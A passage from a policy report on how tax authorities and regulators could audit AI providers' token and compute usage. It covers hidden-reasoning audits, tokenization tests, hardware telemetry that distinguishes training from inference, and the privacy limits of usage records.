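The norm rate can also undercharge providers with long requests and overcharge those with short ones. Suppose the norm is 5,000 tokens a request. A provider whose requests average 20,000 tokens could report a figure so low that the authority charged the norm instead, and save three-quarters of its tax. An honest provider that mostly gives 1,500-token answers might have to pay for more than three times the tokens its model processed. The authority could prevent the undercharging by setting the norm well above the average and letting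 providers prove a lower figure, but then most charges would depend on that proof rather than on the norm.

A norm rate also requires the authority to know which model answered. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that compares the text a service returns with text from the auditor's own copy of the claimed model. Across 26 honest services, the test's false positive rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. These results are useful for open models, but for a closed model the auditor would need access that the first two stages are supposed to make unnecessary.

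Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on FLOP might be easier to audit than a tax on tokens. They still prefer to tax tokens, because under a FLOP tax a developer that halved the FLOP needed for 1,000 tokens would halve its tax while displacing just as much human work.

### Auditing hidden reasoning

If the tokenizer is public, a customer can recount the tokens in the visible part of an answer, but has to rely on the provider's count for the hidden reasoning, which is often the larger part. Researchers at the University of Maryland have proposed two ways to audit the hidden reasoning.

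*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider uses software chosen by the auditor to turn each hidden token, and the block of text around it, into a numerical fingerprint. The provider then combines the fingerprints into a hash tree, a structure that ends in one short code. Changing any fingerprint would change the code, so the provider can't secretly rewrite its records once the auditor has the code. If a customer disputes a bill, the auditor asks for a sample of fingerprints and checks that they match.

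That establishes how many tokens are in the record, but some could be padding. Two small neural networks therefore test whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

To test this, Sun and colleagues took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written on medicine, code, mathematics and general questions, and added fabricated tokens in five ways. With three fabricated tokens for every genuine one, the better version of the audit detected up to 94.7% of cases on average. When 10% of the tokens were fabricated, it detected 40.1%. The two networks also wrongly rejected about 12% and 17% of genuine samples. A full audit combines several of these judgements, so its false-alarm rate will differ. After a false alarm, the provider has to reveal the original reasoning to clear itself.

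The method depends on the provider's cooperation throughout, and it checks only for tokens that shouldn't be in the record. A provider that left out genuine reasoning would probably pass, although such underreporting is what a tax authority wants to catch.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's later method, PALACE, which needs less from the provider for each audit. A small language model reads the prompt and the answer and estimates how many hidden tokens came between them. Before it can be trained, the provider must release a set of examples with the full reasoning included. Wang and colleagues tested the method on open reasoning data in four subjects and counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 33% of the true number. The best versions were correct for about 88% of general questions,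 65% of coding problems, 64% of mathematics problems and 60% of medical questions. With this accuracy, an auditor couldn't dispute a single bill unless the overcharge was large.

Totals are easier to estimate than individual counts because errors in opposite directions cancel. One version of PALACE was 5–17% off on the total for each subject. A much cruder program that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer came within about 2%, although its individual estimates were mostly poor. This accuracy is encouraging for a monthly charge, but the cruder program had probably just learned the average of its training data. Its totals would become inaccurate if customers began asking harder questions or choosing higher effort settings.

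### Auditing tokenization

Even when the text is visible, its token count can be disputed, because a model can split the same words into tokens in more than one way. "Morocco" might be one token or three. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test to detect providers that report more tokens than the model produced for the same text.

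The auditor sends the provider a series of prompts. For each answer, it uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need for that text, and subtracts the estimate from the number reported. The difference, E, updates a running score:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × E)

The score starts at 1, and λ is a small constant that sets how strongly each answer counts. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and the score tends to stay near 1. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, a limit that keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest provider below 5%.

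For one small Llama model, λ was 0.07. A provider that added one token to every answer would raise the score by 7% each time and pass 20 after about 45 answers, ignoring chance variation. If it added three tokens, it would pass 20 after about 16 answers. In the experiments, the test flagged dishonest providers within about 70 answers and flagged none of the honest ones in 150 audits of each.

All of these providers were simulations running small open models. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which a closed provider would have to supply. The method can't check text the auditor doesn't have, such as hidden reasoning. An understated count only lowers the score. Reversing the sign of E might adapt the method for a tax authority, but Artola Velasco and colleagues didn't test that.

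*Token Inflation* (2026) found that a dishonest provider could defeat CoIn, PALACE and a statistical audit of this kind, because all three rely on evidence the provider controls.

One response is to make the provider prove its computation for a random sample of requests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes such a system, on the reasoning that a provider gains from cheating only if it cheats fairly often. If the provider misreports 1% of requests and each check is reliable, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported request. The provider must not know in advance which requests the auditor will pick, and the auditor needs a complete list to pick from.

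Checking an agent's usage means checking the number of calls as well as the number of tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes inflated token counts from inflated call counts, which can make an agent look busier than it was. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) surveys remedies, including a system of signed usage records that tie tokens to a particular agent and to whoever delegated the work to it. These records would also help with the agent described earlier that splits its calls between two providers.

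### Ansari's ratings of what is ready

A regulator could start with records that AI companies already keep. In September 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference by how close each is to use. Ansari relied mostly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and surveyed Amazon's service in less depth. Fifteen received the top rating, "currently deployable". The table lists those most relevant to counting.

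| Method | Rating | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Token count for each request | Deployable | Standard on all four platforms |
| Separate counts for reasoning and cached tokens | Deployable | Standard on all four platforms |
| Region that served the request | Deployable | Records where a request was routed, not which chip ran it |
| Proof that a stated model ran in secure hardware | Near-term | Available for rented machines, not through the model services |
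| Mathematical proof of each computation | Needs research | Far too slow for leading models |
| Energy used by each request | Speculative | No company offers it |

"Deployable" means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. A company with a reason to falsify the records might still be able to do so. Usage records made for billing have to satisfy customers, who mostly can't check them.

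Ansari therefore rated each of the 20 methods again against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, the company running it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Ansari rated 17 methods inadequate and none adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself, mainly because such an organisation can use infrastructure that the platform's meters don't cover.

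One person rated the methods by judgement, under a rule to choose the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second person independently rated seven of them, picked at random. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, both of which the second person rated more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven methods, one more disagreement could have changed either number substantially. The check makes the ratings a little more credible as a rough ordering, and Ansari claims little more than that.

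### Telling training from serving

A cloud company can get a good idea of what customers are running on its chips without reading their data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, their program told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3% of the time.

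Even a 3% error rate can produce mostly false alarms when training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 rented servers are training, a single reading would flag nearly all of the 10 and about 30 that aren't training. Repeated readings should help, and a cloud company can also ask the customer. When the researchers disguised training in ways the program hadn't seen, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%.

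Those readings come from the chip's own software, which is fine when a cloud company is checking a tenant. If the company under inspection owns the chips, it could falsify the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead used an external probe to measure the power drawn by a single H200 chip, and separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy.

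A power meter for a whole building might be enough to detect training. Training on many chips alternates between heavy calculation and a pause while the chips exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, a program that looks for this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity bill doesn't have enough detail. The most effective disguise they tried escaped detection over a full day in 13% of runs, but it nearly doubled the compute needed in a small training experiment. They haven't yet tested the method on a real data centre, and they warn that large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm.

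All three methods classify the type of computation, but the legal count often depends on its purpose. They would classify generating rollouts as serving, although the EU's guidelines probably count it as training. In the earlier example, generating rollouts took 3.4 million of the 5.9 million chip-hours spent on reinforcement learning. A perfect classifier could correctly label that 58% as inference, but a regulator who subtracted it would get the wrong total. Generating synthetic data raises the same problem. To determine the purpose, someone has to check the developer's job records to see where the output went.

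In a companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari wrote that training and inference can be told apart now, but that this may become harder as their methods converge.

A regulator can still use chip-hours to rule out some developers without classifying the hours. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an H100. A developer that used 2 million hours for everything it did in the relevant period is well under the EU threshold, however it divided them. But the regulator has to add up the hours from every cloud company the developer used and from any chips the developer owns.

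### Open models, private chips and foreign providers

When a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips, no developer or cloud company has a record of the usage. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor this kind of use and would rely on hardware controls instead. Irwin and colleagues likewise suggest researching an international register of advanced chips.

A register would show who could run a large model but not how much they ran it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with meters in a secure part of the chip that count clock cycles or some other sign of activity. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current chips provide little trustworthy data about their own use, and a well-resourced owner can modify them.

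A tax authority may find much of this use not worth pursuing, since the sums can be small, as in the earlier example of a firm running an open model on its own chips. It could reasonably accept an estimate based on the number of chips and inspect only the largest private clusters. A safety regulator can't use the size of the bill to decide what to check, because a small cluster can run a dangerous task.

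Foreign providers may keep good records that the authority can't demand. Ansari notes that one query can involve four countries: the user's, the provider's, the chip maker's and the one where the data centre stands. A tax based on the customer's location depends only on the user's country, which the authority can check against payments and the invoices of local businesses. A compute threshold is harder to check from abroad, because invoices don't show a model's size or how its developer trained it. The authority would need cooperation from the country where the chips are, or could make disclosure a condition of selling in its own market.

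### Privacy and the detail of the records

The most thorough audit would require keeping the text of every query so that someone could recount the tokens later. Ansari observes that such monitoring is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled how much of it privacy laws allow. It would also undo the limits on data retention that some customers now pay for. OpenAI deletes its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of retention, so a tax inspector would normally have no text to recount a year later.

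Calculating a charge doesn't require the text of prompts or responses. The provider could keep a record of each request with the model, the month, the customer's country and the number of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and send the government only monthly totals. Even records without text can reveal something about a customer. For example, a sudden rise in a law firm's use late at night suggests something about its cases. This is a reason to leave exact times out of the records and keep them with the provider.

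The auditor can still test the totals. A provider could commit to the whole month's records with a hash tree, as in CoIn, and then open only a few hundred lines that the auditor picks at random. This would prevent later changes, but it can't reveal a request that was never recorded, so the auditor would still want to see the chip-hours. Small disclosures can also reveal more than they seem to. When Sun and colleagues had a language model reconstruct hidden reasoning from the fingerprints and tokens exposed in an audit, it recovered the gist but little of the wording.

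Monthly totals can't show whether a provider complied with a rule about single tasks. To show that no agent used more than 10^18 FLOP on one task, the provider has to link all of the task's calls, which creates a record of one person's work from beginning to end. The provider could link the calls itself and report only how many tasks exceeded the limit, and an auditor bound by confidentiality could inspect a sample.
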